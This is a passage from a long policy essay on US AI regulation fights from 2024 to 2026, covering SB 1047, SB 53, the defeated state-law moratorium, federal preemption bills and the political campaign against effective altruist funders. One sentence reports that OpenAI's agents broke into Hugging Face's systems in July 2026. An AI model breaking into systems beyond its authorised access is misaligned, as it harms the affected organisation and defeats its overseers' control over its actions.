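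The real margin was probably much smaller. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats and their allies 47, so opponents of the ban needed only four Republican votes to remove it. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, so Blackburn's vote could have been decisive. Susan Collins, another Republican, joined as a co-sponsor of the amendment. Once the ban was certain to fail, other Republicans gained nothing by voting for it. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that Neil Chilson, a supporter of light regulation, later described the final vote as a way to save face. The 99 votes are therefore evidence of how quickly support collapsed, and can't be used to count the senators who opposed the ban on principle.

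### Did the ban fail because the opposition looked genuine?

Two months after the vote, Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a case against funding a mass movement, that the ban failed because senators believed ordinary people opposed it. In his account, Bannon and Blackburn expressed what the public already felt, and the ban's supporters "had no good response". Leicht thinks that if AI safety donors had spent the previous months organising the populist right, the ban's supporters could have traced the phone calls to those donors and told senators to ignore them. He adds in a footnote that PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, also opposed the ban, but he considers its part too small beside Bannon's to discredit the rest of the opposition.

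Several things support him. Nobody could plausibly present Bannon, the Heritage Foundation or 17 Republican governors as a front for effective altruism. After losing, Cruz tried to discredit the result by telling the Senate that it would please China, liberal politicians and "radical left-wing groups", but this made no difference. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republicans' hostility to large technology companies had been the deciding factor. That hostility went back to disputes over social media and the pandemic, long before AI safety groups had much contact with the right.

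Mowshowitz observed that almost nobody in the fight had mentioned catastrophic risk. He had also come to expect people in these debates to favour anything that "doomers" opposed, and he noticed that this time they had not.

But people with links to the network were involved at an important moment. Transformer gives a good deal of credit to LawAI, Encode (the new name of Encode Justice) and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had received a grant recommended by Open Philanthropy. It says Blackburn might not have changed her mind without their campaigning and coalition-building. Their involvement was no secret, and the ban's supporters could have drawn more attention to it. Leicht's explanation depends on who spoke in public, so it doesn't require the network to have stayed out of the fight.

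The opposition was organised too. Davis, a professional activist with connections in the White House, ran the campaign and counted the calls. Senators apparently took the callers seriously anyway, perhaps because they cared more about whether the callers were likely to vote in Republican primaries than about who had asked them to call. If so, openly organised support can work as well as spontaneous support, provided the people are real and the politician needs them. Astroturfing, which disguises a funded campaign as spontaneous support, would still be risky for the reason Leicht gives.

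Alvarez instead attributes the defeat to bad drafting and the effort to squeeze the ban into a budget bill, and she thinks many of the senators who voted to remove it did not oppose a ban in principle. The sequence of events partly supports her. Public anger was already high on Sunday, when Blackburn made the deal. The legal analysis and the calls from Bannon and Davis both reached Blackburn on Monday, so we can't tell which changed her mind, though an account from her staff might settle it. Blackburn's public explanation was about what the text would do to children and creators, and she didn't mention whether the opposition was genuine.

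Alvarez's and Leicht's explanations are compatible. Angry conservatives gave Blackburn an incentive to look for a reason to leave the deal, and a flaw in the text provided one.

The compromise also shows how fragile the coalition was. Cruz briefly won Blackburn over by offering to protect the laws she cared most about, much as Newsom had been able to satisfy the actors separately. Transformer bet that the Senate would have passed a ban limited to laws like SB 1047. On this view, AI safety groups won because the ban also threatened people with more influence.

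### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he recruited experts to help California find another approach. They included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favoured outside evaluation. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing, and in July he expanded it to follow much of the report.

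SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Wiener left out SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown capability, and before the final votes he removed a provision for outside audits.

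SB 53's penalties are also much lower, at up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a model that used $100 million of computing power would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, though only if there was harm or an imminent threat of it. SB 53's fines are small for a company with billions in revenue. The law's main effect is to turn voluntary promises into published commitments that the state can enforce.

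Companies objected less to SB 53, which was milder than SB 1047. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047, but it endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. OpenAI did not endorse the bill and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following comparable federal or European commitments. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of alignment with federal policy, and Meta called the law a step in the right direction. Trade associations had opposed it. Most leading developers already published safety policies, so the law required little new of them. It also bound competitors that might have preferred to publish nothing.

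The network was still involved in SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored the new bill. The Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had run the FTX Future Fund, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. Anthropic's support was another obvious link. Anyone who wanted to call SB 53 an effective altruist bill had at least as much to point to as they had with SB 1047 in 2024.

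Opponents made less use of the small-network argument before SB 53 was signed. OpenAI did subpoena Encode that summer in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and asked about Musk's involvement and Encode's communications about SB 53. Encode had supported part of Musk's case in court. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was behind the group, so it suspected a rival billionaire rather than effective altruists. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, made the subpoena public in October, after Newsom had signed the bill. A few days later Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear, also too late to affect the bill.

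### Attempts to revive the ban

Cruz and his allies kept looking for other ways to override state AI laws, known as preemption. In November 2025 House Republicans considered adding a preemption provision to the annual defence bill, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard". A defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republican votes alone were no longer enough, and Congress left the provision out.

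Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes these steps and notes that none was a statute.

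The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group older than effective altruism, contested each one. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that neither the president nor the commission had the power to cancel state laws.

The pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged the state's AI Act in court. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". But the state already had doubts about the original law and had delayed it in 2025, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

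In Congress, Republicans who wanted preemption began to offer regulation in exchange. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It also proposed federal rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Andy Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state laws would need bipartisan agreement even with the courts and the White House involved.

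The compromise had critics on several sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. The bill would also let a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day (Office of Rep.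 Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act comes close to the ban Transformer had bet on, because it would override state laws on extreme risks while sparing those that matter most to parents and artists. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The delay shows that sparing popular state laws isn't enough to get a bill through quickly. It doesn't prove Transformer wrong, since the bill also adds regulation that the 2025 ban lacked, and Congress passes few bills of any kind.

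The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. If Congress gave companies 30 days to report an incident, California's 15-day limit would stand, but companies in a state with a 60-day limit would have to meet the federal one. Laws that were stricter in some ways and looser in others would be harder to compare. If a state required audits but allowed more time for reports, a court or agency would have to decide whether its law as a whole was more protective.

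Londono (2026) pointed out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Smith (2026) expected in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that state laws would continue to differ, but thought a federal standard was possible.

These later attempts also bear on Leicht's warning. AI safety donors were far more visible in 2026, partly because of their election spending, and the administration attacked them by name. If politicians had begun to dismiss all opposition to a ban as the donors' work, a ban should have become easier to pass. Congress still hasn't passed one, but the 60-vote requirement would have been a serious obstacle even if every senator had accepted the attack on the donors.

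### What the comparison can and can't explain

| Fight | Breadth of coalition | Visibility of the network | Strength of the demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Broad, but many allies had other priorities | High | High: audits, shutdown capability, large fines | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Ban on state AI laws | Very broad, across both parties | Low | Low: leave state laws alone | Removed 99 to 1 in July 2025 |
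| SB 53 | Moderate | Medium to high | Moderate: publish plans, report incidents | Signed in September 2025 |

The results seem to have depended more on what the allies had at stake than on how broad the coalition was. SB 1047 failed despite support from actors, a union and famous scientists, while SB 53 succeeded with less celebrity support. Opponents of the federal moratorium were protecting their own laws, whereas most of SB 1047's allies were helping with somebody else's bill.

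The three results don't show whether the network's visibility or the strength of the demand better explains who won. SB 1047 was the only defeat, and it had both the most visible link to the network and the strongest demand. Separating the two explanations would take a strong bill with no visible link to the network, or a weak one that everybody associated with it.

SB 53 comes close to the second kind. The governor, the author and two of the three sponsors were the same as for SB 1047, and the new third sponsor had close ties to effective altruism. The network was nearly as easy to see, so the bill's weaker demands and the softer opposition from companies better explain why Newsom signed it. Even this comparison isn't clean, because by then Newsom had his own panel's report and had seen from the fight in Congress that voters in both parties cared about AI.

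Advocates of AI safety laws seem to do better when they ask for disclosure than when they ask for liability or control over a model's release. New York offers some further evidence. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for advanced models, after negotiating its terms down to close to those of SB 53. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Settling for disclosure may be a mistake, though, if it doesn't prevent the disasters these advocates fear.

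The federal fight differs from the California ones in a more basic way, because defeating a proposal is usually easier than passing one. If a bill has to clear five stages, such as committees, floor votes and a signature, and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance of passing is only about 33% (0.8⁵). The moratorium was harder to stop than this suggests, because party leaders supported it and it was part of a bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass. Still, its opponents needed only four Republican senators, who didn't have to agree on what should replace it.

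Mowshowitz concluded from the same difference that people trying to stop a bad bill can use every objection that works, even ones they care little about. He thought those trying to pass a good bill need to say what they really want it to do, or they may end up with a law that does something else. A commenter on his post thought the moratorium fight taught the opposite, that advocates should add whatever other groups want and build the largest possible coalition. SB 53 gives some support to both views. Its sponsors were open about catastrophic risk, but the bill also included whistleblower protections and a public computing project to attract people with other concerns.

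The next test may be the FRONTIER Act, if its sponsors reintroduce it in the new Congress with Trahan's changes. Some of its requirements are stronger than SB 1047's, and it has sponsors from both parties. Trump had demanded a light national standard well before the campaign of September 2026, so a veto wouldn't show that the attacks on effective altruism had worked. Republican votes would be better evidence, especially if sponsors who supported the bill in July withdrew and cited its donors as the reason.

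## The campaign against effective altruism in US politics, 2025 to 2026

The opponents of SB 1047 who called it an effective altruist project in 2024 were mostly investors and their allies. By September 2026, the White House and the Defense Department were making the accusation. By then, officials had used it to explain why Americans distrust AI and to attack a company that supplied the military.

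### From David Sacks to the Pentagon

Fortune (2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that the effective altruist and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. A month later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that this lobby had turned the public against AI. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) summarized him as alleging a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. The $1 billion figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on the funding.

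Sacks supported the claim with a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy. But the poll doesn't show what caused the difference. China's government promotes AI and censors the press, which could explain much of the gap. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little, or check whether Americans' views of AI became more negative after the grants began.

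Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a Substack about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He supports the movement, but he has a point, because a campaign about human extinction probably wouldn't make parents worry about cheating on homework.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders of all parties shared this view. The spokesperson defended the funder's opinions but did not address its share of the money.

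On 27 February 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to strong-arm the military. His post is reproduced in *Department of War*, on a forum for effective altruists. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on access for every lawful purpose. He also ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it had negotiated in good faith and supported all lawful uses of AI for national security apart from the two in dispute.

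A company with no ties to effective altruism could have asked for the same two exceptions, and Hegseth would have had the same reason to refuse. His attack came more than six months before the Pentagon's September posts, but Forlini quotes them side by side, which makes the attack look like part of the later campaign.

The administration's view of AI risk also changed during this period. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that by spring 2026 a powerful new model had led officials to reconsider. The donors behind AI safety were largely the same in both years, so they can't explain the change.

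### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

That spring, the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made the accusation with a much larger figure. According to the summary of the group's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a small network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic had spent $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion.

About 86% of the "machine" was therefore money that nobody had given yet (37.8 ÷ 43.7). According to the summary, tens of billions will go to political opponents of the administration once Anthropic's founders sell shares to meet their pledges, but the founders have not said who will receive the money. Of the $5.9 billion already spent, $3.9 billion is Coefficient Giving's grants, apparently for all its causes, which include malaria prevention. Aiden Buzzetti, the group's president, nevertheless claimed that all of the roughly $6 billion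 had supported "Democrats and left-wing causes" (Buzzetti, in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*).

The figures for political donations are also unclear. The summary says that the network gave $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats. Buzzetti's press release applies the same 99.8% to a different group, the founders, directors and employees of Anthropic. A New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* also includes money for AI safety organisations, which aren't candidates or parties, in the $611 million.

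Dustin Moskovitz's political donations do support the charge of partisanship. Bull Moose counts $135 million, all to Democrats. Republicans who might join a coalition could reasonably hesitate over a funder with that record, especially one that has declined some right-of-centre projects. But Moskovitz may have given the money for reasons unrelated to AI, so the total doesn't measure his spending on AI policy.

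Another complaint in the summary is that the network is spreading laws like SB 53 to Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans dominate all five legislatures. If such bills advance there, Republican lawmakers must want them too, which is hard to reconcile with the report's description of a Democratic machine.

Pixel Envy, a technology blog, noted that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees that institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. These ties don't disprove the report, but Bull Moose treats similar ties among effective altruists as proof of coordination.

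### What set off the September attacks

The attacks of September 2026 followed a summer of warnings from inside the AI industry. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. In early September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, tried to explain why the announcement had spread so much further than earlier warnings.

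Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then repeated his call for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international rules (TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"*). Sam Altman of OpenAI also issued warnings.

Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on his social network. In one, he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of AI to warnings about climate change (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He called attempts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation (Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

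Other officials made the link to effective altruism. While the Defense Department posted its slogan about Americanism, Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", as Scribner reported. The following week, Trump again mocked the warnings and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence" (Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026)).

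The timing suggests that officials were reacting to the demand for a slowdown, since nothing about AI safety's donors had changed that week. Besides the familiar fear of losing ground to China, Forlini reports a worry that slower development would hurt a stock market that depended on AI shares. A movement with a hundred small donors would have raised the same concerns by asking for the same thing.

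The attacks also treated Anthropic and its critics within effective altruism as one network, which let officials point to Anthropic's money to discredit the critics' warnings.

### What the accusers documented

News outlets published detailed versions of the accusation that same week. Each cited real payments or jobs and then claimed there was coordination, so the question is how well the evidence supports that claim.

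In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Fox News, 15 September), Mizell (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion push on AI. The funding is real, although $1 billion was also its 2026 allocation for all catastrophic risks, not only AI. Fox attributed the claim of a "coordinated AI doomerism campaign" to critics. A large budget is not enough to show coordination, which would require evidence such as shared instructions or a grant that depended on a particular message.

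The dispute over the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is more fully documented. Tarbell trains journalists for three months and places them in newsrooms for nine (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship*). The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found in 2025 that Tarbell paid the salaries of reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg, Time and NBC News. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had each given between $100,000 and $1 million.

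One of those reporters wrote an NBC story in autumn 2025 about OpenAI's legal threats against non-profits that had criticised it. One of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, was helping to fund the reporter's fellowship. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately and NBC quietly added a disclosure. NBC should have told readers about the funding from the start. But by Tani's account OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, and there is no doubt that the company subpoenaed Encode.

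The Examiner inferred a wider influence from the fellows' choice of subjects, which included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and data centres' energy use. Effective altruists do worry about some of the other subjects fellows covered, such as models that mislead their users. But most of the subjects look more like the ordinary worries Adelstein describes, and critics on the left accuse effective altruists of neglecting several of these harms. The Examiner also found favourable stories, and it gave no example of a donor requesting or changing an article.

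It would help to know what the fellows' colleagues were writing. If other technology reporters at the same outlets covered the same harms just as often, the fellowship probably had little effect on the choice of subjects, though it could still have increased the number of stories. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, which shows how much an outside salary can matter to a shrinking newsroom. Tarbell also grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

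Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, said it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in decisions about coverage. Tani credited the fellows with scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice about reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, had ended its arrangement with a Tarbell fellow after several weeks, having published none of the fellow's work.

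Two days after the Fox story, the Examiner covered the subject again, this time focusing on Anthropic. It reported that the company's allies backed supposedly independent groups that warned about AI (Crozier, 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). This version of the charge resembles Kevin Bass's claim about METR and is as hard to test.

AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI gave $5 million in 2023 to start a programme that helps local newsrooms use AI, according to the American Journalism Project. In September 2026 it promised another $10 million, half of it in credits for its products, to a fellowship run by the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). These grants mainly help newsrooms use AI, whereas Tarbell pays for reporting about it, so Tarbell could influence coverage more directly.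 But an editor whose newsroom depends on OpenAI's money also has a reason to be careful about how it covers the company.

The boldest claim appeared on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown by exploiting *Pacing the Frontier*, the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

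Wang's starting point, that people from the network helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, is correct. The letter disclosed organisational support from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruist conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

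Other links are much weaker. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and Wang presents that job as a tie to effective altruism. The institute promotes technological progress, so working there is poor evidence of wanting to slow AI down. Wang also points out that Anthropic ranks high among the sources of donations to Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte, two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after the break-in was disclosed. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so such rankings count money from employees and company political committees. Obernolte's bill would also override some state safety laws, although groups in the network had fought to protect such laws in 2025.

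The order of events also counts against the word "premeditated". Effective altruists didn't direct OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Lieu and Obernolte introduced their bills five days before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have prompted them. Advocacy groups often act quickly when an event supports their cause, which explains the timing without a prior plan. Messages assigning roles before the break-in, or drafts showing that the groups wrote the bills, would support Wang's stronger claim.

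### Whether official inquiries followed

Republicans in Congress had been asking for investigations into opposition to AI since before the September attacks, but they were mostly interested in foreign governments. In December 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department for information on foreign attempts to shape American AI policy, citing the Biden administration's cooperation with Britain and the European Union (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024)).

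By 2026 suspicion fell mainly on China. In June Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI, Sacks and Michael Kratsios for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI (Gizmodo, *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*). Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese efforts to turn Americans against data centres (Sen. Cotton's office, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). In July six House Republicans made a similar request in a letter that focused on Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in China who funds socialist groups, and did not mention effective altruism (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026).

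Nathaniel Moran, one of the six, joined Lieu two days later to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. He evidently thought his suspicion of foreign money in AI politics was compatible with wanting a way to shut down dangerous systems.

Another possible threat came from the tax authorities. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning non-profits, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations. A letter of objection published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) cited the federal law that bars senior officials from requesting an audit of a particular taxpayer. The groups named were not AI safety organisations, but a foundation whose main donor supports Democrats might still take the report as a warning.

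The critics' side also received some attention. In May, Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. The September campaign does not appear to have led to a public federal inquiry into effective altruist funders. The administration had a slogan and a list of donors, but a legal case would require someone to have broken a law, and it is legal to fund research and advocacy or to share a donor.

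### Election money on both sides

The dispute also reached the 2026 elections, where the industry's supporters started with far more money. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation, raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to news reports collected by Pixel Envy. Sacks launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

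On the other side, Public First set out to raise at least $50 million and support candidates from both parties through two super PACs. Leading the Future had raised two and a half times that target before the election year began. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million, and in July Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

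AI safety philanthropy probably also spent less on direct advocacy in 2025 than Leading the Future raised that year. Even the top of the former CAIP employee's rough range for that spending, about $85 million, is lower. The comparison is imperfect because charities cannot legally fund election campaigns and donors on both sides can give money in other ways.

The critics of the network are also a small group of rich people who know one another, and many of them have investments that regulation could hurt. They also try to shape opinion. Leading the Future runs Build American AI, which launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that a marketing agency had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video warning about China's AI. An agency employee told her the aim was to shift the debate subtly. If the influencers present the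 message as their own opinion without saying who paid, that is astroturfing, which is close to what Sacks accused effective altruists of doing.

Disclosure was incomplete on both sides. Public First is a type of non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, so critics of hidden industry money can't cite it as a model of transparency. Anthropic voluntarily announced its gift and told The Philadelphia Inquirer that good governance needed more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the paper.

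Alex Bores faced the complaint as a candidate for a US House seat in New York. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and his ties to AI safety donors became an issue in the race. But Leading the Future had reason to oppose him whoever his donors were, because he had written the kind of state law that its advocacy group wants a national policy to replace. To find out whether the ties reduced his support, a pollster could tell some voters about his donors and others only about the law, then compare how many in each group turned against him.

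The Democrats' victory in November doesn't show which side's spending worked. Leading the Future and Public First both said they would support candidates from either party, so each could have won some races and lost others.

### The effect on voters, officials and possible allies

The campaign had not persuaded most Americans that AI risk was a hoax. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Forlini also thought that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began. That may be true, but a single poll can't show a rise. The earlier figure that Sacks had cited is no baseline, because it came from a different question:

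| Poll | Question | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by Sacks, November 2025 | Do AI's benefits outweigh its harms? | 39% said yes |
| Politico, reported in September 2026 | How large is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 63% said at least moderate |

Someone could answer yes to the first question and still see a moderate risk of disaster. Measuring the campaign's effect would require asking the same question before and after 14 September, and even then Coxon's resignation and Amodei's warnings would have affected the answers.

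A national average could also stay the same while the parties moved apart. Suppose 63% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were worried before the attacks. If the share then fell to 50% among Republicans and rose to 76% among Democrats, the average of the two would still be 63%, but a bill that needed votes from both parties would be harder to pass. Forlini reports that some people feared such a split, because common ground on AI rules had begun to form. The Politico figure also doesn't measure what voters think of effective altruism, or whether they have heard of it.

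The administration's skepticism was easy to find among Republican senators, but its theory about effective altruists was less evident. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), three senators explained why they doubted the warnings. Cruz saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, businesses had often asked him for regulation because they didn't want competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for their own security products.

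All three distrusted AI companies rather than effective altruism or its charities. Cruz had also opposed state AI laws long before September. Three conversations at the Capitol can't represent a whole party, but they suggest that senators still found the older charge of regulatory capture more useful than the newer one about effective altruism. The regulatory capture charge is also harder for AI safety groups to answer, because Anthropic does support some regulation. Budd opposed a slowdown but wanted companies to put engineering effort into safety, so advocates might win his support for a narrower demand.

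On the left, some potential allies already held similar suspicions. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in The American Prospect on 15 September, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so quickly. They preferred to use existing laws. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* complained that technology companies were "capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. The Pulitzer Center pays journalists to investigate AI's present effects, including surveillance and data centre construction, so it shares the safety groups' interest in holding the companies to account.

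The Prospect's writers distrust the companies' finances, and the Pulitzer Center objects to their influence and message. Neither objection depends on Trump's campaign. Both could still support audits or rules for data centres. They would find it harder to join a campaign that Anthropic paid for, or one that asked them to endorse a slowdown because AI might kill everyone.

News organisations continued to take the network's money. In early October Tarbell announced that it would spend $10 million on AI journalism by the end of 2027 (Tani (2026), *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR was to receive a separate $250,000, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. NPR may have agreed to the grants before the September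 attacks, but it didn't back out afterwards. Newton discloses in his newsletter, Platformer, that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

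## The dispute over building a mass movement

AI companies and their investors can outspend AI safety groups in elections, so some safety advocates hope to beat them by mobilising large numbers of people. They favour an outside strategy, which seeks influence through public opinion, organised groups and votes. The field has mostly used an inside strategy of persuading experts, officials and company staff, largely out of public view. A mass movement might answer the complaint that a small network controls AI safety, but it could also look as if the network had funded it.

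### The case for more allies

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* made the case for a broad movement in April 2026. It relied heavily on Alex McCoy, who then led the left-wing side of Humans First, a new group that campaigned on the risks of AI. McCoy argued that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and political influence by persuasion alone, and that they need allies who can pressure politicians. Those allies, he said, care about jobs, surveillance, children or the data centre being built nearby. He didn't expect conversations about extinction to bring hundreds of people to a protest.

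McCoy calls these everyday worries "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is that a few executives and investors are gathering enormous power and nobody can hold them to account, and that people who fear losing control of AI are fighting the same problem.

Working with these allies would mean giving up some control of the message. Many safety advocates worry that everyday concerns would push extinction risk out of any law that passed. Transformer responds that extinction is already in a weak position, because it ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll. An NBC News poll found that voters viewed AI even less favourably, on balance, than ICE, the federal immigration agency.

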